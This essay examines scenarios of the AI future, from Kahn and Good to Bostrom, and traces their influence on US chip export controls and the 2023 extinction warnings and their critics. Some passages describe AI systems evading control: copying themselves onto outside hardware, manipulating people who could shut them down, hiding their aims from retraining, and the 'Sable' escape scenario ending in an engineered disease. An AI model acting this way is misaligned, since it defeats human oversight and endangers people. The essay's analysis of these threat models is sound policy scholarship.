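# Scenarios of the AI future and their influence on security policy

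## What a scenario is, and how it can influence policy

A scenario of the AI future is a step-by-step account of how artificial intelligence might develop and change the world. The genre goes back at least to the 1960s, when the British mathematician I. J. Good described machines that design better machines, and it has grown quickly since 2023. Scenarios end in many ways, including abundance, human extinction, one state's lasting supremacy, a dictatorship that uses machines to make itself secure, and slow economic change with no upheaval. Academics, heads of AI companies, campaigners and research institutes all write them. Many write for officials, hoping that a minister or general who can picture a danger will act before it arrives. It is hard to say whether these texts have changed what officials do, and whether officials should worry first about what rulers can already do with AI or about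 more capable AI that nobody can control.

### Scenarios, forecasts and imaginaries

A scenario describes how events could connect, including who acts, who responds and what happens next. It may or may not come with a probability. A forecast is a claim about what will happen, or how likely it is, that somebody can later score. For example, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio gave a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 20 years for superhuman intelligence. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) collects this forecast and many others. At a workshop run by the forecasting platform Metaculus and the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a non-profit concerned with AI risk, about twenty people put probabilities on government and company actions. Only five or six answered a typical question, and Metaculus and FLI warned readers not to treat the medians as authoritative.

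Scenario writers often say they are not trying to predict the future. The five stories in the Centre for Future Generations' *The future of AI* run from a new "AI winter", a slump in the technology's fortunes, to an intelligence explosion, meaning rapid, self-reinforcing progress once AI does most AI research. The think tank's staff began with 25 factors and cut them to nine, including whether AI can speed up AI research at least threefold and whether the United States leads China by less than a year. Treating each factor as a yes or a no gave 512 combinations. The staff threw out those they judged inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant, and grouped the rest into about ten types. The Centre for Future Generations calls the result "not predictive", and the selection process supports that description. For example, the staff dropped the case in which powerful models that anyone can download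 circulate without large-scale misuse, because they thought misuse was more relevant to policymakers, not because they thought the case unlikely. The number of stories that end badly therefore reflects how the staff chose them and provides very little evidence of how likely a bad outcome is.

The line between a scenario and a forecast is not always clear. AI 2027, a story with dates about a race to superintelligence, looks like a scenario, but its makers call it a "descriptive forecast" in the AI Futures Project's *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy* (2025). They contrast it with a prescriptive scenario, which shows how they think a government should act. They also admit that the form hides uncertainty. A story has to follow one path, it is awkward to write that something happens "with 38% probability", and readers cannot tell which events the authors are sure of and which they had to fill in.

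A sociotechnical imaginary is shared by a society, whereas a scenario can be the work of one person. Sheila Jasanoff, who coined the term, defines sociotechnical imaginaries as "collectively held, institutionally stabilized, and publicly performed visions of desirable futures", and other scholars have extended the term to futures that people fear. *The Stories We Govern By* (Oldenburg and Papyshev, 2025) cites as an example *Talking AI into being* (Bareis and Katzenbach, 2022), a study of national AI strategies. The governments of China, the United States, France and Germany all presented AI as inevitable and disruptive, and each concluded that its own leadership was needed. Bareis and Katzenbach argue that governments become locked into such visions because they need a return on the money they have already spent.

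Securitisation means presenting an issue as a threat to survival, so that exceptional measures seem justified. In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco non-profit, published a one-sentence statement that placed the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind signed it, as did Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, two of the most cited researchers in the field. The statement proposed no measures, only that AI be treated as a danger that might kill everyone instead of as a technology that governments regulate.

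### The machines and the dangers

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI that can do most cognitive work at least as well as people. Definitions vary, which Grba (2025), in *Insidious Imaginaries*, attributes to the lack of any agreed understanding of intelligence. Superintelligence is AI far more capable than the best humans in nearly every field, though some of the experts whom Amadori and colleagues quote mean a system that outperforms the brightest individual, and others mean one that outperforms all of humanity combined.

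Loss of control means that AI systems act against human intentions in ways people cannot correct. An AI might copy itself onto hardware that its makers do not control, or manipulate the people who could switch it off. Control could also be lost without a revolt, if armies and firms hand over one decision after another because slower competitors lose, until nobody can take the decisions back. Authors use the phrase differently, which can mislead readers. *AI Survival Stories*, by Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, uses "loss of control" for a world in which AI holds political power but leaves people a good deal of freedom in their private lives, and does not count that as an existential risk.

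Authoritarian use is the use of AI by a government or faction to surveil, censor, coerce or escape accountability. It requires no breakthrough, and the AI does exactly what its owners want. The remedies for it can therefore conflict with the remedies for misuse or runaway AI, as *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* (2026) argues. People who fear misuse or runaway AI will want to restrict access to the best models, research findings and open models, while those who fear concentrated power will want AI spread widely and want to know what governments and laboratories do with it in secret. A government that plans around one scenario may make another more likely.

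### Two ways of sorting the visions

Amadori and colleagues, who work at the AI company Conjecture and at ControlAI, a group that campaigns against building superintelligence, divide expert opinion into three doctrines. According to the dominance doctrine, whoever first builds superintelligence gains a decisive strategic advantage, Nick Bostrom's term for a lead large enough to dominate all rivals. On this view, once AI does AI research, a small lead grows until nobody can catch up. The leader then uses this capacity to develop weapons, such as missile defences that undo nuclear deterrence or cyberattacks that leave an enemy unable to retaliate.

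Believers in the extinction doctrine accept most of this but reject the premise that the builders will stay in control of what they build. They argue that almost any goal is easier to reach with more energy and more computers, so an uncontrolled superintelligence would sooner or later take what people need to live. Believers in the replacement doctrine expect AI to take over many human tasks, perhaps nearly all, while states, markets and the balance of power remain recognisable. The doctrines therefore differ on whether AI will become overwhelmingly powerful and, if it does, whether its owners could control it.

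Amadori and colleagues concede that many people don't fit neatly into one doctrine. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, appears in all three. He has written that democracies might turn a lead in AI into a durable advantage, has put the chance of a civilisation-scale catastrophe, including one from misuse or conflict, at 10% to 25%, and has described a future of cured diseases and fast growth within a familiar political order. It seems better to treat the doctrines as arguments that one person can combine than as camps.

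Oldenburg and Papyshev distinguish three groups by their attitude to risk. The existential-risk group warns of catastrophe and wants global containment. The accelerationists want AI developed without restrictions and see regulation as the threat. The critical group rejects both visions and points to present harms, such as surveillance, racial bias and the exploitation of workers.

The evidence for this scheme is thin because Oldenburg and Papyshev used only one text for each group. They used a problem statement by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that expects superintelligence to kill everyone, for the first group, the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen's *Techno-Optimist Manifesto* for the accelerationists, and the research philosophy of the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR) for the critics. They deliberately chose manifesto-style texts and found that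 all three authors treat the future as fixed unless people adopt the proposed remedy, as manifestos generally do. Three documents cannot show whether the many researchers who hold milder versions of these views think the same way, and Oldenburg and Papyshev call their analysis a snapshot.

The two schemes match on extinction but on little else. Oldenburg and Papyshev's *The Stories We Govern By* treats Andreessen and DAIR as opposites. Amadori and colleagues place Andreessen in the replacement doctrine, and people concerned mainly with bias or exploitation today would have to go there too, since they also don't expect superintelligence to overturn the world. Their dominance doctrine has no group of its own in *The Stories We Govern By*. It blends into accelerationism there, although a strategist who wants the state to run the AI race would disagree with an investor who wants the state to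 stay out of it.

Neither scheme has a separate category for authoritarian use. Amadori and colleagues split it between coups by whoever controls a superintelligence and the mass manipulation that worries replacement theorists, while Oldenburg and Papyshev place surveillance among the critics' concerns. Anyone ranking the dangers has to recombine these parts.

### Why detail persuades

Each event added to a scenario makes the whole story less likely, or at best equally likely, because more things have to come true. Yet readers tend to find a story more likely as events are added. The psychologists Tversky and Kahneman call this error the conjunction fallacy in their 1983 paper *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, and they found it even among people with statistical training.

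In July 1982, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman questioned 115 participants at a forecasting congress in Istanbul, most of them professional analysts. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. The other estimated the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that relations would be suspended that year. The geometric mean was 0.14% for the suspension alone and 0.47% for both events, although two events together cannot be more likely than either one alone. Each participant saw only one version, so no one noticed the contradiction. An official who reads a single scenario also has no second version to compare it with.

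Tversky and Kahneman attribute this to the invasion supplying a cause for the break. People naturally ask how likely a break would be if Russia invaded, and that higher figure raises their estimate of both events happening. People make this kind of error less often when they think in counts. In a problem about heart attacks, 65% of students rated the combination of a heart attack and an age over 55 as more common than a heart attack alone. The error rate fell to 11% when other students gave numbers out of 100 men and first estimated how many were over 55. The AI Futures Project acknowledges a related hazard for writers, who find a story easier to imagine after working it out in painstaking detail and so rate it as more likely.

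A scenario can be unlikely even when each of its steps is likely. Suppose a scenario has five steps: AI automates AI research, progress then speeds up sharply, one company pulls well ahead of the rest, its government takes over the project, and a rival government sabotages it. If each step has an 80% chance (an invented figure) once the earlier ones have happened, the whole scenario has a chance of 0.8⁵, or about 33%.

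A good reply is that people who fear an outcome need not rely on a single scenario. If three independent routes lead to the same catastrophe and each has a 20% chance, the chance of avoiding all three is 0.8³, or about 51%, so the chance of catastrophe is about 49%. Tversky and Kahneman also noted that reasoning by scenario leads people to overestimate the chance that a plan will succeed through a series of likely steps, and to underestimate the chance of a failure that can come about in many unlikely ways.

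However, this result depends heavily on the routes being independent. If the three routes share one cause and occur together or not at all, the chance stays at 20%. If no two can occur together, it rises to 60%. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), an analysis of paths to disaster, likewise cautions that its routes need not be independent, mutually exclusive or equally likely.

Arguments about AI risk can be conjunctive or disjunctive, as the forum post *Conjunctive vs. disjunctive risk models* points out. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith multiplies the probabilities of six conditions and puts the chance of catastrophe by 2070 above 10%. He adds that such estimates are lower bounds, since catastrophe could also occur without all six. In *AGI ruin scenarios are likely (and disjunctive)* (2022), Nate Soares of MIRI, posting as So8res,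 instead lists the many things that must go right for humanity to survive and puts the chance of ruin above 90%. He grants that survival is more likely than simple multiplication suggests, because a world competent enough to solve one problem is more likely to solve the next.

Cappelen and colleagues reverse the argument again. In their model, any one of four barriers is enough to save humanity: science stalls, governments ban the research, the machines have goals that spare people, or people reliably detect and disable the dangerous ones. Disaster therefore requires all four barriers to fail. The arithmetic is sound in all three cases, but the result depends heavily on whether the author treats survival or disaster as the outcome that requires a chain of events.

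### What counts as influence

A persuasive scenario may still leave policy where it was. Oldenburg and Papyshev find the assumptions of their three groups in several governments' policies, for example in the 2023 American executive order that used the amount of computing power behind a model as a trigger for regulation. They then admit that it is "unclear" how such ideas reach policymakers. Resemblance alone is weak evidence, since an official and an author may simply have read the same older book. Evidence that a text influenced policy comes in four grades, from weakest to strongest:

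1. An official read the text.
2. An official cited it.
3. Officials adopted its terms.
4. Officials took a decision that would otherwise have differed.

Claims of influence often blur these grades. *AI going rogue?* (Bareis, Ackerl and Heil, 2026), a review of 81 papers on AI and existential risk, asserts that the story of catastrophic AI is already shaping policy, but its examples differ greatly in strength. Ursula von der Leyen, the President of the European Commission, repeated the Center for AI Safety's extinction warning to the European Parliament in September 2023, which counts as citation. In California, the Center helped draft SB 1047, a bill that would have required safety tests for AI models and made companies liable for harm. Its text referred to catastrophic harm from models that did not yet exist, so legislators took up the terms as well, and the case would have come close to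 the fourth grade if the governor had signed the bill.

The same review also credits Elon Musk's alliance with Donald Trump, and the ties of Andreessen and the investor Peter Thiel to Vice President JD Vance, with bringing the existential-risk agenda into American policymaking. Such ties are evidence of access, but not that policymakers read any scenarios. Andreessen is also an unlikely advocate for that agenda, because in his manifesto he treats fear of AI as an enemy of progress.

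A text does not have to pass through the grades in order. An official can pick up a phrase from a colleague without ever opening the document it came from, and a minister who settled on export controls years ago can defend them in this year's vocabulary. Showing that a text reached the fourth grade requires something to compare with, such as a draft from before the text appeared, a dated change of position, testimony from someone who was present, or a similar government that never encountered the text and chose differently. Without such evidence, the text may only have supplied new words for a decision that would have been made anyway.

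## From Cold War planning to chip controls, 1950s to 2022

### Kahn's invented case histories

Herman Kahn, a physicist, began writing scenarios of nuclear war in the 1950s at the RAND Corporation, a research institute that worked mainly for the US Air Force. Military planners usually study past campaigns, but nobody had fought a war in which both sides had nuclear weapons, so Kahn invented case histories. He would start from a crisis and work out what each government might do next, how its opponent would interpret the move, and which choices both had left. In *The Year 2000* (1967), Kahn and Anthony Wiener wrote that scenarios should show step by step how a situation could come about, and what each actor could do at each step to prevent it or help it along.

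Kahn wanted officials to plan for the failure of deterrence. In *On Thermonuclear War* (1960), he listed possible outcomes of a nuclear war for the United States, from 2 million dead and a one-year economic recovery to 160 million dead and a 100-year recovery. He argued that a government should care a great deal which of these occurred, and that civil defence was therefore worth paying for. The book appalled many readers. James Newman, reviewing it in *Scientific American*, called it a moral tract on mass murder, and other critics feared that leaders who had planned a nuclear war in such detail would be more willing to risk one. Critics later made much the same complaint about AI race scenarios.

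People who write about superintelligence have to guess what the machine will be like as well as how people will respond to it. Kahn mostly had to guess about people, because the bombs in his scenarios existed and physicists had measured their effects.

### The intelligence explosion

I. J. Good, who had broken German codes with Alan Turing during the Second World War, supplied the machine. His 1965 paper *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* contains an argument that later scenario writers have used ever since:

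1. An ultraintelligent machine would far surpass any person at every intellectual activity.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. An ultraintelligent machine could therefore design better machines than people can.
4. Those machines could design better ones still, and an "intelligence explosion" would leave people far behind.

Good concluded that the first such machine would be the last invention people need to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to control it. He did not explain how to make it docile. He also thought that one would more likely than not exist by the end of the twentieth century, and that human survival depended on building one early.

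The weak point is the move to the fourth step. A machine that can design a better machine may take a long time to do so. Suppose the first machine needs 12 months to design its successor, and each generation works twice as fast as the last. If every design is equally hard, the generations take 12 months, 6 months, 3 months and so on, and the whole series fits into two years. If each design is three times as hard as the one before, they take 12 months, 18 months and 27 months, and progress slows even though the machines keep improving. Good's argument needs the extra premise that design ability grows faster than design difficulty, and he gave no evidence for it.

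Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science fiction novelist, extended the argument to politics. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, a talk for a NASA-sponsored symposium in 1993, he predicted that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years, and said he would be surprised if it arrived before 2005 or after 2030. He did not think governments could stop it, even if all of them were terrified. He argued that every advance in automation brings such a large economic and military advantage that a country which forbids it only ensures that someone else gets it first. This is the core of the race narrative, the claim that two powers are competing for AGI and the winner will dominate, though Vinge named no particular rival. He probably overstated the point, since most governments gave up biological weapons by treaty in the 1970s, but the Soviet Union secretly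 kept a large programme, which gives his argument some support.

### What a lead is worth

In *Superintelligence* (2014) the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom expressed the speed of an explosion as a fraction:

rate of improvement in intelligence = optimisation power ÷ recalcitrance

Optimisation power is the skilled design effort that goes into a system, and recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. At first people supply nearly all the effort. Once the system supplies most of it, every improvement in its intelligence also increases the effort. In these terms, Good's missing premise is that recalcitrance does not rise as fast as optimisation power.

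Bostrom then asked whether the leading project would gain a decisive strategic advantage over all others. That depends largely on how long the explosion lasts compared with the gap between rivals. In past technology races that gap was typically a few months to a few years; the Soviet Union tested an atomic bomb four years after the United States. If the explosion takes decades, several projects will go through it together, but if it takes days, the leader will probably finish before anyone else starts. For durations in between, the outcome depends on the size of the lead and how quickly rivals can imitate the leader.

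Suppose a project is six months ahead of its nearest rival when its AI takes over the research, and research then runs ten times faster. Before the rival reaches the same starting point, the leader makes 10 × 0.5 = 5 years' worth of progress at the old pace, which leaves the rival's technology five years behind. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, relied on this reasoning in 2024 when he argued that the United States must reach superintelligence before China.

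The calculation assumes that nobody steals the leader's work. A trained AI model is a file of numbers, and a rival that copies the file catches up at once, as long as it has enough computers to run it. A rival can also narrow the gap more slowly by hiring the leader's staff, reading its papers or learning which approach worked. If imitation saves the rival four-fifths of the work, the five-year gap shrinks to one year.

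Physical bottlenecks reduce the value of a lead just as much. If half of all research time goes on things AI cannot speed up, such as experiments and chip deliveries, and AI does the rest ten times faster, a year's work takes 0.5 + 0.5/10 = 0.55 years. Research is then only about 1.8 times faster, and a six-month lead equals about eleven months of work at the old pace. The lead also disappears if the technology reaches a ceiling, because the rival will reach the same ceiling six months later.

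Even a five-year gap would not guarantee domination. The United States alone had atomic bombs from 1945 to 1949, but it had few at first, and its monopoly did not keep the Soviet Union out of eastern Europe. Mateusz, a writer at the research group Convergence Analysis, adds that American forces failed to impose the governments they wanted in Vietnam, Afghanistan and Iraq, although they were far stronger than their opponents. These cases show that it is hard to rule people by means the stronger side finds morally acceptable. They are weaker evidence that a leader would fail if it had no such scruples or only wanted to disarm its rival.

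Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, argue that the assumptions behind a race also make it extremely dangerous. If superintelligence brings a decisive military advantage, and governments know this, a government that is falling behind has a strong reason to attack before the leader builds it. This objection is strongest against people who are confident in Bostrom's argument. Someone who thinks a lead would bring only a moderate advantage has less reason to fear such an attack, but also much less reason to race.

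### The race idea reaches Washington

In July 2017 China's State Council published a plan to make the country a world leader in AI by 2030. American defence and technology circles reacted quickly, according to *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* (2026), an article on the AI news site Transformer. In a sponsored article in *The Atlantic*, the consultancy Booz Allen and the think tank CSIS described a contest at least as consequential as the space race. Facebook's head, Mark Zuckerberg, told senators in 2018 that restricting technologies such as facial recognition would let Chinese companies get ahead.

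US officials also heard claims of a race to AGI five years before the chip controls. In 2017, Sam Altman of OpenAI told US intelligence officials that China had begun an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions of dollars of public money to keep up. One official decided it was a sales pitch, according to Transformer, which cites the *New Yorker*.

By November of that year, two Cambridge researchers had written a warning about such talk, *An AI race for strategic advantage* (Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2018). They distinguished the dangers of a race from the dangers of describing AI development as one. A real race could lead developers to cut corners on safety and make conflict more likely, and talk of a race might help to start it. They asked researchers to look for ways to present AI that would encourage cooperation. They also accepted that the rhetoric partly reflected real changes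 in strategy. This makes their warning hard to test, because if two states compete harder after years of race talk, the talk may have caused the competition or merely described it.

In February 2018, *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*, by Miles Brundage, Shahar Avin and 24 others, presented a different set of scenarios. It considered only deliberate misuse of technology that existed or seemed plausible within five years. In one story, a cleaning robot carrying a hidden bomb slips in among a ministry's own robots, cleans as they do until it recognises the finance minister, and then explodes. In another, a man angry about corruption buys smoke bombs for a protest speech, and a police officer comes to his workplace because a prediction system has flagged him as a threat. The Chinese authorities in Xinjiang were already using software to pick out people for investigation. None of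 the stories depended on AGI or a race. The paper's recommendations were also modest, mostly that policymakers and AI researchers should work together and borrow good practice from computer security.

Some of the co-authors soon turned to China and chips. Helen Toner and Carrick Flynn went to work at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank founded at Georgetown University in 2019. Flynn wrote in 2020 about the machines that print advanced chips. China could not make these machines itself.

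Congress had meanwhile created the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence. Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, was its chair, and Robert Work, a former deputy defence secretary, was vice-chair. Its fifteen members also included Safra Catz of Oracle, Andy Jassy of Amazon, and senior figures from Microsoft and Google, so several commissioners worked for companies that stood to gain from military spending on AI. Jason Matheny, the first director of CSET, was also a member.

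In its final report of March 2021, the commission proposed a fivefold increase in Pentagon spending on AI, more federal research money, closer ties between the military and AI companies, and tighter controls on exports of chipmaking equipment. It wanted the United States to stay at least two generations ahead of China in chips. The commission spoke of a race for AI supremacy, but said it was unlike the race to the moon because AI is not a single breakthrough. This suggests that the commission did not expect the first AGI to settle the contest.

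### The controls of October 2022

On 7 October 2022 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security restricted exports to China of advanced computing chips, computers containing them and certain chipmaking equipment. CSIS's *A Seismic Shift* called the restrictions the most expansive export control action in decades.

The chip controls relied largely on older methods. *Hard Then, Harder Now* (2025) compares them with the record of CoCom, the committee through which the United States and its allies kept sensitive technology from the Soviet bloc during the Cold War. The legal tool came from Donald Trump's first administration, which in 2020 used the foreign direct product rule against the Chinese telecoms company Huawei. Under this rule, Washington can control goods made abroad if their makers rely on American technology. Chris McGuire, who worked on the controls at the National Security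 Council (NSC), said in the Council on Foreign Relations' 2026 podcast *U.S.-China AI Race Escalates* that Trump's officials had kept all chips covered by the rule from Huawei, while Joe Biden's kept certain chips from all of China.

The officials who planned the chip controls had worked on them before taking office. The Wire China's *Walling Off China* (2025), which draws on interviews with more than two dozen current and former officials, names Tarun Chhabra, Ben Buchanan and Saif Khan, who had co-authored CSET reports calling for tighter control of chips and chipmaking equipment. All three joined the Biden administration, along with Matheny and with McGuire, who had led research at Schmidt's commission. Chhabra became a main architect of the policy. The team started on chipmaking equipment during the presidential transition and later extended the plan to AI chips.

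Matheny is the clearest link to the existential-risk community. He had studied existential risk at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, which Bostrom founded, and held a senior White House technology post while the NSC was shaping the policy. CSET also received money from the foundation Open Philanthropy, which is concerned with global catastrophic risks and is Transformer's main funder. The link is much weaker for Chhabra, Khan and McGuire. They had worked for an institute with such a donor, or alongside people who had, which is weak evidence of what they believed.

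The controls then took more than a year to get through the government. Christopher Chivvis and Senkai Hsia interviewed 33 former officials for a history published by the Carnegie Endowment (2026). They report that senior NSC members approved an internal technology strategy in the summer of 2021 and that a first plan was ready by the end of that year. The Treasury objected that China would catch up anyway, and that a China dependent on American chips would be easier to bargain with. The decision eventually sped up because Nvidia was about to begin full production of its H100 chip, which officials did not want Chinese companies to have, and because China's military exercises around Taiwan in August 2022 made a confrontational step easier to take.

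### Military rivalry, computing power or AGI

In public, officials gave military and economic reasons. The law firm Thompson Hine's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule to Implement Additional Export Controls* (2022) quotes the Bureau of Industry and Security's aim of restricting chips "used in military applications". Three weeks before the rule appeared, Biden's national security adviser explained the change of strategy in *Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan* (2022). Sullivan said the United States had been content with a lead of a couple of generations but now had to "maintain as large of a lead as possible". He spoke of military modernisation and never mentioned AGI. At the end of September, Chhabra talked about extending "absolute advantage" in an interview for Brookings' *Global China* (2022) and said controls should cover technologies that are hard to reproduce.

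This silence about AGI is only weak evidence that officials were not thinking about it. Chivvis and Hsia report that the team worked in relative secrecy to hide the extent of its planning from China, and a speech about winning a race to AGI would have revealed it.

The rule's wording is consistent with several motives. It covered chips that combine high processing power with fast connections to other chips, which matter when thousands of chips train one AI model. But it defined a supercomputer by its speed in 64-bit or 32-bit arithmetic, high-precision formats that physicists use to simulate nuclear explosions. AI developers usually train models at lower precision.

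There is good evidence that officials cared about computing power for AI in particular. According to Chivvis and Hsia, they gave up the goal of a two-generation lead because China could soon combine many older chips to match the computing power of the newest ones. That reasoning makes most sense if one believes in scaling laws, the observed tendency of AI models to improve as developers train them with more computing power, and McGuire says the team bet on these laws. Chris Miller, a historian of the chip industry quoted in Brookings' *If superintelligence isn't imminent, the Trump administration may be right*, calls the expected effect of advanced chips on AI "the real cause" of the controls. CSIS's *Choking off China's Access to the Future of AI* described the policy as aimed at China's AI within days of its announcement, the month before OpenAI released ChatGPT, so hindsight cannot explain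 all of this evidence.

Believing in scaling laws is different from believing that the first country to reach AGI will dominate the world. The best evidence that officials held the stronger belief is in the Carnegie history, where former officials describe the controls as essential to winning "the race to artificial general intelligence". But they said this in interviews about three years later, when AGI was a common topic in Washington. Chivvis and Hsia also warn that their interviewees may have flattered themselves. Transformer says that concern about AGI partly drove Biden's policy, but it also reports that the ideas of imminent AGI, sudden take-off and decisive strategic advantage became popular in policy circles after ChatGPT came out, when the first controls were already in force.

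Several people close to the decision seem not to have needed the AGI argument to support the controls. McGuire recalls that some colleagues were certain the scaling laws would hold, while he thought it a strong possibility, and that all of them expected the controls to be worthwhile either way. The Pentagon worried that China's forces were catching up. Biden, who settled the dispute with the Treasury, thought it common sense not to give China technology that could endanger American lives. Sullivan told the podcast The Cognitive Revolution in 2025 that he had taken the possibility of very powerful AI seriously in office, but that he has a hard time with ideas such as recursive self-improvement, a newer name for Good's argument.

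The proposals from CSET and the commission rank near the top of the four grades of influence set out earlier, which run from reading a text to taking a decision that would otherwise have differed. The people who wrote them went into government and carried them out. Washington would probably have tightened some controls anyway, since Trump's officials had already blacklisted China's leading chipmaker and pressed the Netherlands to hold back its best chipmaking machines. But a ban on AI chips for all of China is much harder to explain without the belief in scaling. The goal also changed between the commission's two-generation target of 2021 and Sullivan's speech of 2022, and the reason officials give is related to computing power.

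The evidence for the influence of Bostrom's argument is much weaker. Matheny surely knew the argument, but no public document from before the controls shows the officials in charge citing it or using its terms, so for 2022 the evidence does not reach even the second grade. The strategy paper of summer 2021 would be the best place to look for such evidence, because it dates from before ChatGPT and before anyone was asked to recall the reasons behind it.

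## The extinction warnings of 2023 and the quarrel over present harms

OpenAI released ChatGPT less than eight weeks after the chip controls, and a much stronger model, GPT-4, on 14 March 2023. Until then, few people outside research circles had heard the argument that superintelligence might kill everyone. By the autumn, political leaders were repeating it in speeches.

### The letter and the sentence

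The Future of Life Institute's open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, dated 22 March 2023, called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. If the laboratories did not agree quickly, it wanted governments to impose a moratorium. Under the proposal, developers and outside experts would use the pause to write shared safety rules, and independent auditors would check that companies followed them. The letter also called for new regulators, tracking of large pools of computing power, and liability for harm. More than 31,000 people signed it, including Yoshua Bengio, Elon Musk and Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak.

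FLI argued that AI systems were starting to match people at general tasks, that even their makers could not understand or reliably control them, and that competition was pushing every company to go faster. By this reasoning, a company that stopped alone would fall behind, so a pause had to cover everyone. No laboratory paused. Some readers doubted Musk's sincerity because he had founded a new AI company, xAI, that same month, but a collective failure to stop would also follow from FLI's argument about competition.

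The one-sentence statement of 30 May asked for much less. The Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk* explained that experts found it hard to voice their worst fears, and that a short text would show them how many others agreed. Besides Geoffrey Hinton and the company heads, the signatories included Bill Gates, professors at Chinese universities and a former president of Estonia. No leader of Meta signed. The center's director, Dan Hendrycks, argued in its *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) that governments should build institutions before the danger arrives, pointing out that few people had been thinking about pandemics before COVID-19. He added that governments had to deal with misinformation and malicious use at the same time.

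The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had not signed the March letter, which would have set their work back six months, but they signed the one-sentence statement in May, which required no action from them.

### Yudkowsky and Soares's argument

Neither text explains in any detail why an AI would kill people. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, and Nate Soares, its president, do so in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They begin with how companies make AI models. Engineers adjust billions of numbers until the model's output improves, rather than writing its behaviour line by line, and end up with a system whose inner workings they cannot read.

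Training of this kind rewards behaviour, and many different aims can produce the same behaviour during training. Yudkowsky and Soares compare it to evolution, which gave people a taste for sweetness because sugar supplied energy. Once people could, they invented sucralose, which is sweet but supplies almost no energy. A superintelligence would likewise have options it never had in training, and would probably use them for ends its makers neither intended nor foresaw. Under the extinction doctrine, almost any such end would lead it to take the resources people live on. It would also have reason to remove people who might build a rival machine. Yudkowsky and Soares expect people to lose the resulting conflict but do not claim to know how, just as a chess beginner can predict losing to a grandmaster without predicting the moves.

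Their last step is that developers can test safety methods only on systems too weak to take over. The methods must then work the first time on a system that is strong enough, because nobody gets a second attempt if they fail.

The middle of the book is a scenario in which an AI called Sable escapes its company's control, gathers money and human helpers, and releases an engineered disease. Yudkowsky and Soares present it as an illustration, not a prediction. They want a worldwide halt, under which nobody could own more than about eight of the best 2024 chips without international monitoring. States would be ready to bomb a data centre that broke the ban. FLI's demands have also grown. Its 2025 statement, with more than 134,000 signatures, calls for a prohibition on superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be built safely and the public strongly supports it.

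The comparison with evolution supports the claim that aims can drift, but not that they must drift as far as Yudkowsky and Soares think. No one guided evolution by inspecting brains and correcting mistakes, while developers can inspect a model, test it and retrain it. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that inspection methods are crude, and that retraining may only teach a model to hide its aims.

The argument about a single attempt depends heavily on how fast AI improves. If each model is only slightly stronger than the last, developers will see dangerous behaviour in systems that cannot yet do lasting damage. If an intelligence explosion skips those stages, what they learned from weak systems may not apply to strong ones. A reader can therefore doubt that everyone would die and still accept the May 2023 statement, which requires only that the risk be large enough to deserve attention.

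### The reply from researchers on present harms

FLI's letter cited *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (2021), a paper about the harms of large language models. The paper's four listed authors, Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell, objected within days. In a reply published by DAIR (2023), they wrote that AI was already doing damage and that people and companies were responsible for it. They said companies were taking artists' work without payment and exploiting the workers who filter disturbing material, while a few firms gained ever more power.

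Gebru and her colleagues also thought the phrase "powerful digital minds" was itself harmful because it leads people to trust chatbots too much and to blame a machine for what its builders did. They called for laws requiring companies to disclose their training data and be accountable for what their systems produce.

Gebru and her colleagues overstated their case when they said that FLI had addressed none of the ongoing harms. FLI had asked about propaganda and lost jobs, and had recommended liability and watermarks for synthetic media. Gebru and her colleagues welcomed the watermarks. But FLI wrote about most of these harms as things that might happen, and left out the artists and the workers. In Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*, Mitchell said that ignoring active harms "is a privilege that some of us don't have".

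The objections became sharper in May, when the companies' leaders warned of extinction. Sætra and Danaher (2023), in *Resolving the battle of short- vs. long-term AI risks*, quote the computer scientist Joanna Bryson, who called the warning "regulatory interference" and suggested that its real purpose was to slow or misdirect the European Union's AI Act. In Scientific American's *AI Causes Real Harm. Let’s Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype*, Alex Hanna and Bender argued that such warnings draw regulators away from wrongful arrests, wage theft and discrimination in housing. They also claimed that language models cannot reason, which is harder to defend now that newer models plainly solve problems nobody had solved for them. The rest of their argument does not depend on that claim, since a faulty face-recognition match can put an innocent person in jail however capable chatbots become.

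A warning that a product might end the world also advertises the product's power. This may explain why some executives were willing to give it, but it does not explain the campaigners very well. The Center for AI Safety went on to help draft California's SB 1047, and OpenAI, whose head had signed the Center's statement, opposed the bill. The suspicion that such warnings are marketing has persisted nonetheless. When companies warn of catastrophe while spending hundreds of billions of dollars on faster development, critics hear "either hypocrisy or fear-based marketing", according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026).

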